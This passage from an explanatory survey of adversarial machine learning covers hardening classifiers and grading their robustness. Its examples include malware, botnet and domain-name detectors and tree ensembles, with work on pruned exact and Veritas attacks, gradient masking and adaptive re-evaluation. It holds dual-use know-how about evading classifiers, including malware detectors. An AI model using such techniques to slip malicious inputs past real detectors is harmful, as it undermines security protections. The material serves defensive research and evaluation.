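For botnet traffic, the unrealistic examples protected the classifier completely or almost completely (the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table). They also reduced performance on unaltered traffic less than the realistic examples did. For text, they provided between a third and just over half of the improvement that realistic examples did, and for malware they provided almost no improvement.

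Hardening the malware classifier with examples that obeyed only some of the rules didn't help. Dyrmishi and colleagues also hardened it with MoEvA2, an attack whose examples all satisfied the constraints the team had written down, such as that the number of imported functions of each kind can't exceed the total. The resulting classifier's accuracy under AIMED was 75.75%, slightly lower than with no hardening.

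#### When did the unrealistic examples help?

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealistic examples helped harden the model when they changed the same features as realistic ones, in a similar direction and by a similar amount. For botnet traffic, the average cosine between the two directions was between 0.88 and 0.97. Both attacks also changed the number of bytes sent through port 443 more than any other feature, so training on either attack taught the classifier not to rely on that feature.

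For malware, the cosine was only 0.39, and the changes differed greatly in size. To make sizes comparable across tasks, the length of each change was divided by the distance from the original input to the nearest real example of the attacker's target class. AIMED's changes averaged 42 times that distance, and PGD's only 0.02 times. Training on small changes near the original programs left the classifier exposed to the much larger changes that are possible while keeping a program working.

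For text, the misspellings gave only partial protection, and direction and size don't explain why. The cosines were 0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets examined, and the sizes were closer than for botnet traffic, where FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's on two of the three datasets. The misspellings seem to have protected only partially because they lacked variety. In the model's internal representation, the misspelled examples formed tight clusters, while those with synonyms were more scattered, by 72% for positive film reviews. The misspellings therefore missed regions that the synonyms reached.

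An attack used for hardening needs to reach a variety of inputs, but its changes don't need to vary in size. Forcing every pixel's change to its maximum size did no harm on CIFAR-10, because PGD still searched for the worst combination of signs. The text attack, however, was limited in the places it could reach. The attack on the tree ensemble was limited in the same way, so the ensemble was never trained on small changes to many pixels.

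These conditions are plausible, but Dyrmishi and colleagues identified them after seeing the results, and from only three tasks. The tasks also differed in the type of model and the hardening procedure. For example, the team attacked the botnet classifier repeatedly during training but retrained the malware classifier on a fixed set of examples. Using a fixed set can't fully explain the failure on malware, since it worked when the examples came from AIMED.

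PGD saved the most time where training on its examples failed to protect the model. AIMED takes 45.3 seconds per example and PGD takes 0.002 seconds, so generating 1,500 training examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. For botnet traffic, where PGD gave full protection, FENCE was only eight times slower than PGD.

Producing more of the examples that take little compute didn't make up for their faults. Increasing unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no noticeable effect, and neither did extending training on misspelled text from 5 epochs to 20. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples that don't help on a small scale never will. A fourfold increase can't prove that, but the results suggest testing a small batch against a realistic attack before generating millions more.

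## What does one shortcut do to all three goals?

All three goals require attacking the same model on thousands of inputs, and most attacks start every search from scratch. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples for a given tree ensemble tend to change the same few features, so they let the attack change only those. The restricted search is several times faster, but it can miss an adversarial example or return one that is further from the original input than necessary. Their experiments measure how these errors affect adversarial accuracy and empirical robustness, but for hardening they offer only an argument.

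### A small tree ensemble

In a tree ensemble, each tree's tests lead the input to a leaf that holds a number, and the sum of these numbers determines the label. In the three trees below, a positive sum gives one label and a negative sum gives the other. The trees come from an example in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024).

| Tree | Leaf values |
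|---|---|
| 1 | 3 if age is below 40; otherwise −13 |
| 2 | −1 if height is below 200; otherwise −14 if age is below 50, and 5 if not |
| 3 | 7 if body mass index (BMI) is below 28; otherwise −1 if height is below 200, and −16 if not |

A 32-year-old who is 175 cm tall and has a BMI of 20 gets 3 − 1 + 7 = 9. Suppose the positive label is correct, and count one year, one centimetre and one BMI point as changes of equal size. (With real data, researchers would rescale the features first.) Raising the age to 40 brings the total to −7, and raising the height to 200 brings it to −4. Raising the BMI to 28 leaves it at 1, still positive. The nearest adversarial example under the ℓ∞ norm is therefore at distance 8.

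The total stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow, and an attack has to search through combinations of leaves instead. Fifty trees with 64 leaves each have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but most are impossible because they require, for example, an age both below 40 and above 50.

### The exact attack as a set of equations

The exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues turns this search into a mixed-integer linear program. For the small ensemble, the program has four variables for the tests (1 if true, 0 if false):

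- p₁: age below 40
- p₂: age below 50
- p₃: height below 200
- p₄: BMI below 28

Trees 2 and 3 share p₃ because they contain the same test. Anyone below 40 is also below 50, so the program includes the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂. If a, b and c are the variables for the leaves of tree 2, in the order of the table, their constraints are

a + b + c = 1, a = p₃, b ≤ p₂, c ≤ 1 − p₂

The other trees have similar constraints. The total is the sum of each leaf variable multiplied by its leaf value, and it must be negative for the label to change.

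The ℓ∞ norm requires one more variable, D, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature:

8(1 − p₁) + 10(1 − p₂) ≤ D
25(1 − p₃) ≤ D
8(1 − p₄) ≤ D

The left side of the first line is 0 if the age stays below 40, 8 if it rises to 40 and 18 if it rises to 50. The solver finds the smallest D that satisfies all the constraints. Here it sets p₁ to 0 and the other three to 1, which gives D = 8.

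### Veritas

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced a faster search called Veritas. Cascioli and colleagues give it a budget ε, and it looks for the change within that budget that pushes the total furthest towards the wrong label. Used this way, Veritas is a maximum-confidence attack, unlike the exact attack, which is minimum-norm.

Veritas chooses leaves one tree at a time. It scores each partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the value of the most damaging leaf still reachable in each remaining tree. This score is optimistic because those most damaging leaves may be incompatible with one another. At each step, Veritas extends the partial combination with the best score.

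With ε = 30, every leaf in the small ensemble is within reach, and the lowest leaves of the three trees sum to −13 − 14 − 16 = −43. Choosing −13 in tree 1 keeps −43 possible, while choosing 3 allows −27 at best. After −13, the −14 leaf in tree 2 still allows −43, and the other two leaves allow only −15 and −24. Adding the −16 leaf in tree 3 completes the combination at −43. This is the optimum because no unfinished combination can give a lower total.

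The nearest input with that total has an age of 40, a height of 200 cm and a BMI of 28. Its distance is 25 because Veritas also raised the height to increase confidence, even though changing the age alone was enough to flip the label.

Proving that a combination is optimal can take too long on a large ensemble. Veritas can therefore prioritize more complete combinations whose scores are close to the best, to quickly find a solution within a set margin of the optimum. A search that stops early also gives a bound on the optimal score, and if that bound has the correct sign, no adversarial example exists within ε. Cascioli and colleagues still class Veritas as an approximate attack. On four datasets, they found it 25 to 60 times faster than LT-attack, another approximate method with the same success rate.

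### Freezing most of the features

Cascioli and colleagues used the exact attack to generate 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets, MNIST and a collection of spam web pages. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. The researchers suggest that some parts of an ensemble are unusually sensitive, so crossing a few thresholds there changes the total a lot.

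The shortcut freezes every feature outside a chosen set at its original value. Any test on a frozen feature then has a known outcome, so the shortcut removes the test and keeps only the branch that the input would take. If height is frozen at 175, for example, tree 2 shrinks to the single value −1, and tree 3 becomes 7 for a BMI below 28 and −1 otherwise. The exact attack then has fewer variables, and Veritas has fewer leaves to combine. Because the frozen values differ from one input to the next, the full ensemble has to be pruned again for each input.

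Any adversarial example found in the pruned ensemble also fools the full one. The proof has three steps:

1. The original input x gets the same total from both ensembles, because pruning removes only branches that x doesn't take.
2. The altered input x′ has the same frozen values as x. At every removed test it would therefore have taken the branch that remains, so x′ also gets the same total from both ensembles.
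3. The pruned ensemble gives x and x′ different labels, so the full ensemble does too.

Pruning doesn't affect the distance between x and x′ either, so x′ stays within the budget.

A failed search proves robustness only against an attacker who can't change the frozen features. Suppose ε is 10, only height and BMI are free, and the age stays at 32. Height can't reach 200 within the budget, and raising the BMI to 28 leaves the total at 1, so the search correctly finds no adversarial example for the pruned ensemble. But raising the age to 40 would have fooled the full ensemble.

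A mixed search deals with this by running the pruned search first, with a short time limit, and then the full search if the pruned one finds nothing. It can find an adversarial example whenever the full search can, but it may return a different one because it stops as soon as the pruned search succeeds.

### Choosing which features to leave free

Freeing more features reduces the number of misses but also makes the pruned search slower. Cascioli and colleagues use up to 500 inputs, in batches of 100, to choose a set:

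1. They run the full search on the first batch and count how often each feature changes.
2. They free the 5% of features that change most often, run the mixed search on the next batch, and count the inputs for which the pruned search finds no adversarial example but the full search does.
3. If the count is low enough, they keep this set. Otherwise they update the ranking and test 10%, 20% and 30% of the features in turn, each on a new batch.
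4. If all four sets fail, they free 40%. With more than that, they consider the full search more efficient.

A low number of misses in one batch could be luck, so they compute the highest miss rate compatible with that number and accept the set only if the rate is below 25%. They allow the whole procedure a chance of at most 10% of wrongly accepting a set, which leaves 2.5% for each of the four tests. At a true miss rate of 25%, a batch of 100 would contain 16 or fewer misses about 2.1% of the time and 17 or fewer about 3.8% of the time, so a set passes with at most about 16 misses.

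The 40% set is a fallback that hasn't passed any test, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It was needed in only 17 of 300 runs.

The 25% limit is generous because the full search can correct the misses later. For one XGBoost ensemble attacked with Veritas, a limit of 10% or 25% made the mixed search 6.3 times as fast as the full search. At 5%, the mixed search needed more features to pass the test, and the speedup fell to 3.7. At 50%, such a small set of features passed at the usual confidence level that the mixed search often had to fall back on the full one, and the speedup was 1.9.

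### How much faster, and how many misses?

The experiments cover ten datasets with between 33 and 784 features, all turned into two-label problems. On each dataset, Cascioli and colleagues trained three types of ensemble:

- **XGBoost** adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
- **A random forest** averages trees that it trains separately.
- **GROOT** is a random forest whose training procedure chooses tests that are harder to exploit.

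They attacked each type with both the exact attack and Veritas, which makes 60 combinations. For each combination, they attacked 10,000 test inputs and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. The full search had up to one minute per input and six hours per run. The pruned search had one second per input with the exact attack and a tenth of a second with Veritas.

| | Pruned search | Mixed search |
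|---|---|---|
| Average speedup over full search | 9 times | 4 times |
| Smallest and largest speedup | 1.4 and 36.2 | 1.1 and 20.5 |
| Average for XGBoost | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Average for random forests | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Average for GROOT | 11.4 | 4.9 |

A few very large gains raise these averages. The median speedup over the 60 combinations is 5.7 for the pruned search and just under 3 for the mixed search.

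In the NeurIPS paper, the pruned search left 17% of the features free on average. It missed adversarial examples for 7.5% of the inputs on average and 17.1% at most, well below the 25% limit. The first version, which Cascioli and colleagues posted in February 2024, covered only XGBoost and random forests. In it, they reported an average speedup of 7.7 times and a miss rate of 6.4% on average and 11.8% at most.

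The mixed search fell back on the full search for 10.5% of inputs on average, but those inputs can take up most of the running time. When Veritas attacked a random forest on the vehicle dataset, the full search took 42.8 minutes and the pruned search took 4.7. The mixed search needed the full search for a third of the inputs. If those inputs had taken average time, the mixed search would have finished in about 19 minutes, but it took 38.9. So the inputs on which the pruned search fails also tend to be slow for the full search.

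The shortcut gave no consistent benefit on datasets with fewer than 25 features, and Cascioli and colleagues tested it only under the ℓ∞ norm and with two labels. Extending it to more labels isn't trivial, because methods that compare labels in pairs can give incorrect results. Devos and colleagues found that this happened between 7% and 30% of the time on multi-class tree ensembles.

### Adversarial accuracy survives, if the full search has the last word

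The covtype dataset describes patches of forest with 54 features. When Cascioli and colleagues ran the exact attack on its XGBoost ensemble, the selection procedure freed 5.6% of the features, or about three. The pruned search found no adversarial example for 11.7% of the inputs, and for 11.3% the full search did find one. No search timed out, so the full search failed on the difference:

11.7% − 11.3% = 0.4%

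Out of 10,000 inputs, the pruned search fails to fool 1,170, but about 1,130 of these are misses and only about 40 are robust. Using the pruned search alone would give an adversarial accuracy of 11.7% on the attacked inputs instead of 0.4%. Of the inputs that seemed robust, 97% weren't, even though the miss rate of 11.3% looks tolerable.

The mixed search gives 0.4%, the same as the full search, in 4.7 minutes instead of 9.9. The pruned search alone would have taken 3.0 minutes, so correcting the result adds less than two minutes.

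The table repeats the calculation for other ensembles. All figures are shares of the inputs attacked, and the last column is the first column minus misses and timeouts.

| Dataset, ensemble and attack | Pruned search finds nothing | Misses | Timeouts of the pruned search | Full search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype, XGBoost, exact | 11.7% | 11.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| vehicle, XGBoost, exact | 12.2% | 12.2% | under 1% | about 0% |
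| vehicle, random forest, exact | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0% | about 0% |
| roadsafety, GROOT, exact | 34.3% | 15.2% | 0% | 19.1% |
| vehicle, random forest, Veritas | 32.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | about 0.1% |

The second and third rows compare two models on the same data at the same budget. The pruned search makes XGBoost look 9.6 points more robust than the random forest solely because of the choice of frozen features. The full search fools both models on practically every input.

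In the last row, counting only misses understates how often the pruned search fails. Cascioli and colleagues count a miss only when the search finishes without finding an adversarial example. They exclude the 15.6% of inputs on which it ran out of time, although nearly all of these have an adversarial example. An evaluator who treated every failure as robustness would report 32.8% robustness instead of about 0.1%. Over all 60 combinations, the pruned search found an adversarial example for 90% of the inputs that have one, counting timeouts as failures.

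Cascioli and colleagues conclude that the mixed search speeds up the calculation of adversarial accuracy "without affecting its value". This is correct in comparison with the full search, but the full search isn't always right. If it times out on an input, the mixed search can too, and any approximation in Veritas carries over to the mixed search. Timeouts were rare here, occurring on at most 1.2% of the inputs the full search attempted.

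The mixed search can also do slightly better than the full one. An input may be easier to attack when only a few features are free to change, so the pruned search can succeed where the full search would time out. On the higgs dataset, for instance, Veritas timed out on 1.1% of the GROOT inputs with the full search and on fewer than 1% with the mixed search. The score then falls only because the attack has found more adversarial examples.

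The larger gain is that an evaluator can test more inputs. On the prostate dataset, the full exact search on the random forest reached its six-hour limit with 64.2% of the 10,000 inputs untested. The mixed search tested all of them in two and a half hours.

### Distances go up with one attack and down with the other

The fallback doesn't help empirical robustness in the same way. It runs only when the pruned search finds nothing, so if the pruned search finds an adversarial example that is too far away, the mixed search keeps it.

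The small ensemble shows why the size of this error depends on the attack. Each cell below gives the distance the attack returns for the 32-year-old when only certain features can change.

| Free features | Exact attack | Veritas, ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 | 25 |
| Age and BMI | 8 | 8 |
| Height and BMI | 25 | 25 |

Without frozen features, the exact attack finds the minimum distance, so freezing features can only leave that distance unchanged or increase it. Veritas searches for confidence and changes the height whenever it can. Freezing the height prevents that change, so Veritas returns a closer example.

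The experiments show the same pattern. The table gives the average distances that Cascioli and colleagues measured for some of the ensembles. (For random forests and GROOT, the exact attack faced smaller ensembles than Veritas did.)

| Dataset and ensemble | ε | Exact attack, full → mixed | Veritas, full → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| covtype, XGBoost | 0.1 | 0.018 → 0.038 | 0.094 → 0.088 |
| MNIST, XGBoost | 0.3 | 0.006 → 0.020 | 0.289 → 0.257 |
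| vehicle, XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.042 | 0.140 → 0.134 |
| miniboone, XGBoost | 0.08 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.060 → 0.029 |
| covtype, random forest | 0.3 | 0.102 → 0.117 | 0.272 → 0.251 |
| MNIST, GROOT | 0.4 | 0.277 → 0.298 | 0.397 → 0.390 |
| roadsafety, GROOT | 0.2 | 0.092 → 0.092 | 0.191 → 0.188 |

With the exact attack, the mixed search doubled the estimated distance for XGBoost on covtype and more than tripled it on MNIST. One likely reason is the ℓ∞ norm, which counts only the largest change. The full search can change hundreds of pixels by 0.006 each, and the distance is the same as if it had changed only one. If most pixels are frozen, the rest must change more to have the same effect.

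The overestimates are proportionally smaller for models that were already robust, which distorts comparisons. On MNIST, GROOT's average distance is about 46 times XGBoost's under the full search, but only 15 times under the mixed search. The mixed search still ranks the two models correctly, but it makes GROOT's advantage look about a third of its true size.

With Veritas, the average distance fell in all 30 combinations of dataset and ensemble. Cascioli and colleagues describe the differences as small, and most are, but on miniboone the average fell by half for XGBoost and GROOT and by about a third for the random forest.

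The lower distances are closer to the exact values, but the Veritas distances mostly reflect the budget, with or without the shortcut. For XGBoost on MNIST, the two Veritas averages are 0.289 and 0.257 under a budget of 0.3, while the exact average is 0.006. Veritas can also minimise distance directly, but the experiments didn't use this option.

#### An exception among the exact results

Cascioli and colleagues state that the pruned and mixed searches overestimate the distance when the attack is exact. For GROOT on the roadsafety dataset, however, the average distance is 0.075 with the pruned search and 0.092 with the full search. The pruned search can't return a shorter distance than the full search for the same input, so the two averages must cover different inputs. The pruned search found no adversarial example for 34.3% of the inputs, and if these tend to be the ones with distant adversarial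 examples, leaving them out lowers the average. The mixed search adds back those for which the full search finds an adversarial example, and its average is again 0.092.

Even the full search's average is probably too low for this ensemble. The search found no adversarial example within the budget of 0.2 for about 19% of the inputs, so their distances are at least 0.2. Counting them at exactly 0.2 would raise the average to about 0.11.

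#### Keeping the speed without the error

An evaluator who needs exact distances can still run the pruned search first. The full search then only has to look for a closer adversarial example. Kantchelian and colleagues similarly gave the solver the result of the fast greedy attack as a starting point for their hardened ensemble.

The mixed search also works inside a binary search over budgets. It returns the same yes-or-no answer as the full search at each budget, so the binary search should arrive at the same distance. The saving would be smaller, because every budget tested below the true distance requires a full search to confirm that no adversarial example exists within it.

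### For hardening, the argument is untested

Cascioli and colleagues recommend the pruned search without the fallback for hardening, because it produces many more adversarial examples in a given time and misses matter less. Their figures support the first reason. With the exact attack on the covtype XGBoost ensemble, full search produces about 60,000 adversarial examples an hour, while pruned search produces about 177,000, not counting its failures.

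They don't retrain any ensemble on these examples, so there is no direct evidence that the extra examples make a model harder to fool. Having many examples may not help much if they are too alike, and all of these change the same small set of features, about three of 54 for covtype. A longer search can't correct this, because it still misses any input that is vulnerable only through a frozen feature. The hardened ensemble might come to rely more on features that the training attack never changed.

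This resembles adversarial boosting, where training on large changes to a few pixels left the ensemble more vulnerable to small changes across the whole image. A trainer could reduce the risk by reselecting the free features as the model changes. Each round of adversarial boosting attacks 11,876 images, so using up to 500 searches to reselect the features would add up to about 4% more searches. Several rounds could probably use the same selection, since each round adds only one tree.

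The pruned examples may also be weaker training material. Hardening with the min-max formula needs changes that make the model as wrong as possible, and Veritas searches for such changes. The probability that the ensembles gave to the wrong label differed by 0.05 to 0.38 on average between full and pruned Veritas. The full search can change every feature that the pruned search can, so apart from approximation errors, its examples must be the ones with the higher probabilities. The differences were mostly below 0.05 for the exact attack, whose examples only just cross the decision boundary with or without pruning.

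More recent work confirms that a tree ensemble can learn from the output of an approximate attack, though not from a pruned one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) retrained classifiers after enlarging the training set by 25% with examples from Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack. On a phishing dataset, XGBoost's score on a robustness index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack, almost level with a random forest's 0.769. XGBoost's score fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from small differences in the output.

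To test the shortcut, one could harden one ensemble on pruned examples and another on full-search examples, using the same computing time for each. Attacking both ensembles with every feature free to change would then show whether the larger number of pruned examples makes up for their frozen features.

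## Can the attack that hardened a model also grade it?

A team that has just hardened a model can easily reuse the same attack for the final test, but a high score shows only that this attack, with these settings, rarely finds an adversarial example within ε. There may be others within ε that it misses.

Hardening can raise the measured accuracy, (R + M) ÷ n, by increasing either R, the number of robust inputs, or M, the number of inputs whose adversarial examples the attack misses. Suppose that before hardening, an attack breaks 95 of 100 inputs and misses adversarial examples for the other five. After hardening, it breaks only 30, and of the other 70, 30 are robust and 40 are misses. The measured accuracy has risen from 5% to 70%, but the true adversarial accuracy has risen only from 0% to 30%.

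### Old examples, a fresh run or a different attack

The team could test the finished model on adversarial examples saved from training, rerun the training attack, or run a different attack. A model with one feature shows how the results can differ. The attacker may change the feature by up to 1 in either direction, and the training attack takes a single step of length 1 in the direction of the gradient.

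The attack changes the feature by +1 and finds an error in the original model. Training corrects the model's error on this stored example. A fresh run of the attack may then change the feature by −1 and find another error. Once further training corrects that error too, neither the stored examples nor a fresh run reveals an error. If the model still misclassifies the input when the feature changes by 0.4 to 0.7, only an attack with smaller steps will find the error.

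### A network that weakened its own training attack

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found this problem in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that two of them had earlier helped to harden with a single-step attack. The attack changes each pixel by up to 16/256 to push the network's prediction towards the label it rated least likely. The table gives the hardened network's error rate in different tests, all with the same limit on pixel changes.

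| Test of the hardened network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 22.0% |
| Training attack, run again | 26.6% |
| Same attack, computed on the unhardened Inception v3 | 35.6% |
| Same attack, computed on another network, Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps instead of one | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The network is almost as accurate under its training attack as it is without an attack. The attack with a random first step also computes only one gradient, but it causes more than twice as many errors. Hardening lowered the error rate under this random-start attack from 80.0% to 64.8%, a gain of about 15 points, but the gain appears to be 43 points when measured with the training attack.

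Rerunning the training attack on the hardened network was a weaker test here than using examples computed on the unhardened network. Training had changed the loss so that the gradient at the original image no longer pointed towards high loss. A single step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found before hardening, but only 7% afterwards. The gradients became less useful even though their average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Examples computed on the hardened network were also less effective against other networks, causing errors on 31.1% of images in Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the unhardened network.

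Tramèr and colleagues explain this by noting that training on a single-step attack can achieve a low training loss in two very different ways. Either no point within ε has a high loss, or such points exist and the attack doesn't reach them. They compare the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network hardened in this way was more than 90% accurate against the random-start attack but only 18.0% accurate against PGD with 20 steps. (Wong and colleagues later made single-step training work with a different random start.)

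Their remedy is to compute some of the training examples on other, fixed networks. Training doesn't change those networks, so it can't weaken attacks computed on them. They compared the hardened Inception v3 with a version that had also trained on examples from three other networks. The new version had a higher error rate under the single-step attack (43.3% instead of 26.6%), but a lower one under the most damaging of 20 attacks computed on networks that neither version had seen in training (33.4% instead of 40.8%). Someone worried about black-box attackers would therefore choose the wrong network if they ranked the two by the training attack. Both versions remained similarly vulnerable to white-box attacks with a random start or several steps.

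### Published defences under new attacks

Designers can also make gradients useless on purpose, in which case the attack used to harden the model may have been weak from the start. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

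One of them, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on this code, so its designers built a version of PGD for it and used that to both harden and test the network. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255, the hardened network's accuracy under this attack was 80%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this figure, then replaced each jump in the code with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, which lowered accuracy to 30%.

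The network of Mądry and colleagues, hardened with ordinary PGD and no encoding, kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. The encoding had weakened the training attack, so the combined defence was less robust than adversarial training alone, although its original score was far higher. There was a warning sign in the designers' own results, where examples computed on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

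By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they selected and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. They used only known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen. In many cases the defence's designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Several defences combined with adversarial training were again less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack didn't reliably find adversarial examples.

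These re-evaluations are now old, and the defences they broke are no longer serious candidates, but researchers still make the same mistake. In a neighbouring field, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) re-evaluated defences against attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. The defences alter the gradients these attacks depend on, but researchers had continued to test them with fixed attacks and fixed settings. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information.

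MeanSparse is a recent example for misclassification. This network component's apparent advantage on RobustBench disappeared under an adapted attack. The correction was about two percentage points, compared with the 50 that thermometer encoding lost. The networks MeanSparse was added to had already undergone adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes such training as empirically robust, though not against kinds of change that the training left out.

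### Hardening against one attack and testing with another

*Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024) shows how unevenly protection against one attack can carry over to others. Malware on a hijacked computer often contacts its operator by trying many machine-generated domain names, a few of which the operator has registered. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer trained classifiers to recognise such names and built 32 white-box attacks to disguise them. Thirty of the attacks change the vectors that represent the characters inside the network, then round the result to a valid domain name. The other two, HotFlip and MaskDGA, replace characters directly.

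They hardened one classifier on all these attacks, then ran each attack against it again. They also trained classifiers on all but one group of attacks. The table gives the share of disguised malicious names that each classifier accepted as harmless in the first of five splits of the data. For Carlini–Wagner and PGD, it shows results for one of six rounding methods.

| Attack used in the test | No hardening | Hardened on all attacks | Hardened without this attack |
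|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 25% | 24% |
| PGD (ℓ∞) | 99% | 66% | 69% |
| MaskDGA | 99% | 77% | 92% |
| HotFlip | over 99% | 96% | 99% |

Protection against Carlini–Wagner came entirely from training on other attacks. HotFlip still succeeded almost every time, even though the classifier had trained on its examples. A team that tested with Carlini–Wagner would therefore have reached a very different conclusion from one that tested with HotFlip. Small details of an attack also mattered. PGD's success rate on the fully hardened classifier ranged from 17% to 94% across the other rounding methods.

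Hardening sometimes also protected classifiers against attacks that were nothing like the training attacks. No classifier had trained on an attack that replaces about half of a name's characters with hyphens. Averaged over the five splits, this attack fooled the unhardened classifiers 99.9% of the time and the hardened ones 40.0% of the time.

These percentages can't be converted into adversarial accuracy, because the attacks have no ε. Nobody reads the names that malware looks up, so the attacker can change them completely. Drichel and colleagues note that a powerful enough attack will eventually produce names that look like genuine harmless ones, which the classifier should accept. Even so, these tests are much more informative than those in the 14 earlier studies they reviewed. Five of those studies did no hardening, four tested the hardened classifier only against the attack used to harden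 it, and five hardened on a single attack and tested on one or two others.

#### Other kinds of change

Protection can also fail to carry over between kinds of perturbation. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) hardened networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of perturbation, each at a range of budgets. One was elastic deformation, which bends an image by shifting its pixels smoothly. Training on large elastic deformations made the networks more accurate against large deformations and less accurate against every other kind of attack. Compared with training under the ℓ∞ norm, training under ℓ2 gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others, an advantage that testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would hide.

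Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that such a conflict is sometimes unavoidable. In their simplest case, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features are almost pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. Take 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02:

- A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by an ℓ∞ change of 0.04. But an ℓ1 change of 2 can turn that feature from +1 into −1.
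- A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time, and an ℓ1 change of 2 hardly affects their sum, which averages 200 in size. But an ℓ∞ change of 0.04 to every feature reverses the average sum and leaves the classifier right only 2.3% of the time.

No classifier can do better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 2η and ℓ1 attacks with a budget of 2.

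#### An attack that changes only some features

The same example suggests what could go wrong when hardening uses an attack that freezes most features, as the pruned search of Cascioli and colleagues does. Suppose the training attack can change only the strong feature, by up to 2. Training can then succeed by making the classifier rely on the weak features. The classifier is 97.7% accurate under that attack, however often we rerun it, but an attacker who can change every feature needs only a fiftieth of the budget to defeat it.

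A real tree ensemble might similarly become robust in the features that the training attack changes and stay weak, or become weaker, in the others. This is an inference, not a finding. An experiment could test it by attacking an ensemble before and after hardening, each time with the same ε and three different sets of free features:

1. the features that were free during training
2. only the features that were frozen during training
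3. all features

If accuracy rises in the first test but stays level or falls in the second, hardening has protected only the features it trained on. The third test measures adversarial accuracy against an unrestricted attacker. An exact attack would be best for all three tests, because an approximate one might fail more often on the hardened ensemble for reasons unrelated to its robustness.

### When the training attack is a fair test

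A team can still use one attack for both purposes if the attack is strong and the team runs it afresh on the finished model. The attack then searches for that model's weaknesses and not those of an earlier version. Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to harden their CIFAR-10 network and to test it. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the Mądry group's claims, and AutoAttack later lowered the network's accuracy only slightly further than PGD had.

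A low score is informative whichever attack produced it. In the domain-name study, rerunning HotFlip showed that hardening had failed against that attack. Rerunning the attacks also showed that the classifiers from the five data splits had very different weaknesses, so Drichel and colleagues recommend rerunning them after every hardening.

It is hard to know whether an attack is still strong after training. Tramèr and Boneh hardened an MNIST network with iterative gradient attacks under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The network seemed robust to all three, but its accuracy under attacks that don't use gradients was only 52%. The way it had learned to resist ℓ∞ changes masked the gradients for the other two norms. Because an attack can be strong on one model and weak on another, the team needs at least one attack of a different kind to check whether the rerun is a fair test.

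An exact attack that can change any feature is an exception, because it can both harden a model and grade it. When the attack finishes, its proof is valid however the model was trained. In practice it may not finish, as happened with the hardened ensemble of Kantchelian and colleagues.

### An order of work

A team that has to harden a model and measure the result could proceed as follows:

1. **Define the attacker.** Choose the norm, ε and the features that an attacker can change before hardening begins. Set aside test inputs, and reserve at least one attack that will play no part in training.
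2. **Harden with a fast attack.** Every epoch, run a stronger attack on a small batch of inputs outside the test set. This catches catastrophic overfitting.
3. **Freeze the model and rerun the training attack on it.** If the attack still succeeds often, return to training. If it fails, continue testing.
4. **Make the search stronger.** Free every feature the attacker could change, and use more steps than in training. Kang and colleagues used 10 steps for most training attacks and 50 for testing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions and can help in choosing one.
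5. **Change the kind of search.** Include an attack without gradients and examples computed on the unhardened model. Sampling 100,000 random points around an input should not reveal errors that the gradient attack missed. If it does, the gradient attack is failing.
6. **Design an attack for this particular model.** Athalye and colleagues compare this final adaptive attack to a model's evaluation on test data. If the team changes the model in response, it has to design a new one.
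7. **Compute the results on the frozen model.** Combine all the attacks input by input for adversarial accuracy, and use minimum-norm attacks for empirical robustness.

If the team later trains the model on examples from the reserved attack, that attack becomes a training attack too, and the team needs to reserve a new one to test the next version.

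## Can the two measures rank the same models differently?

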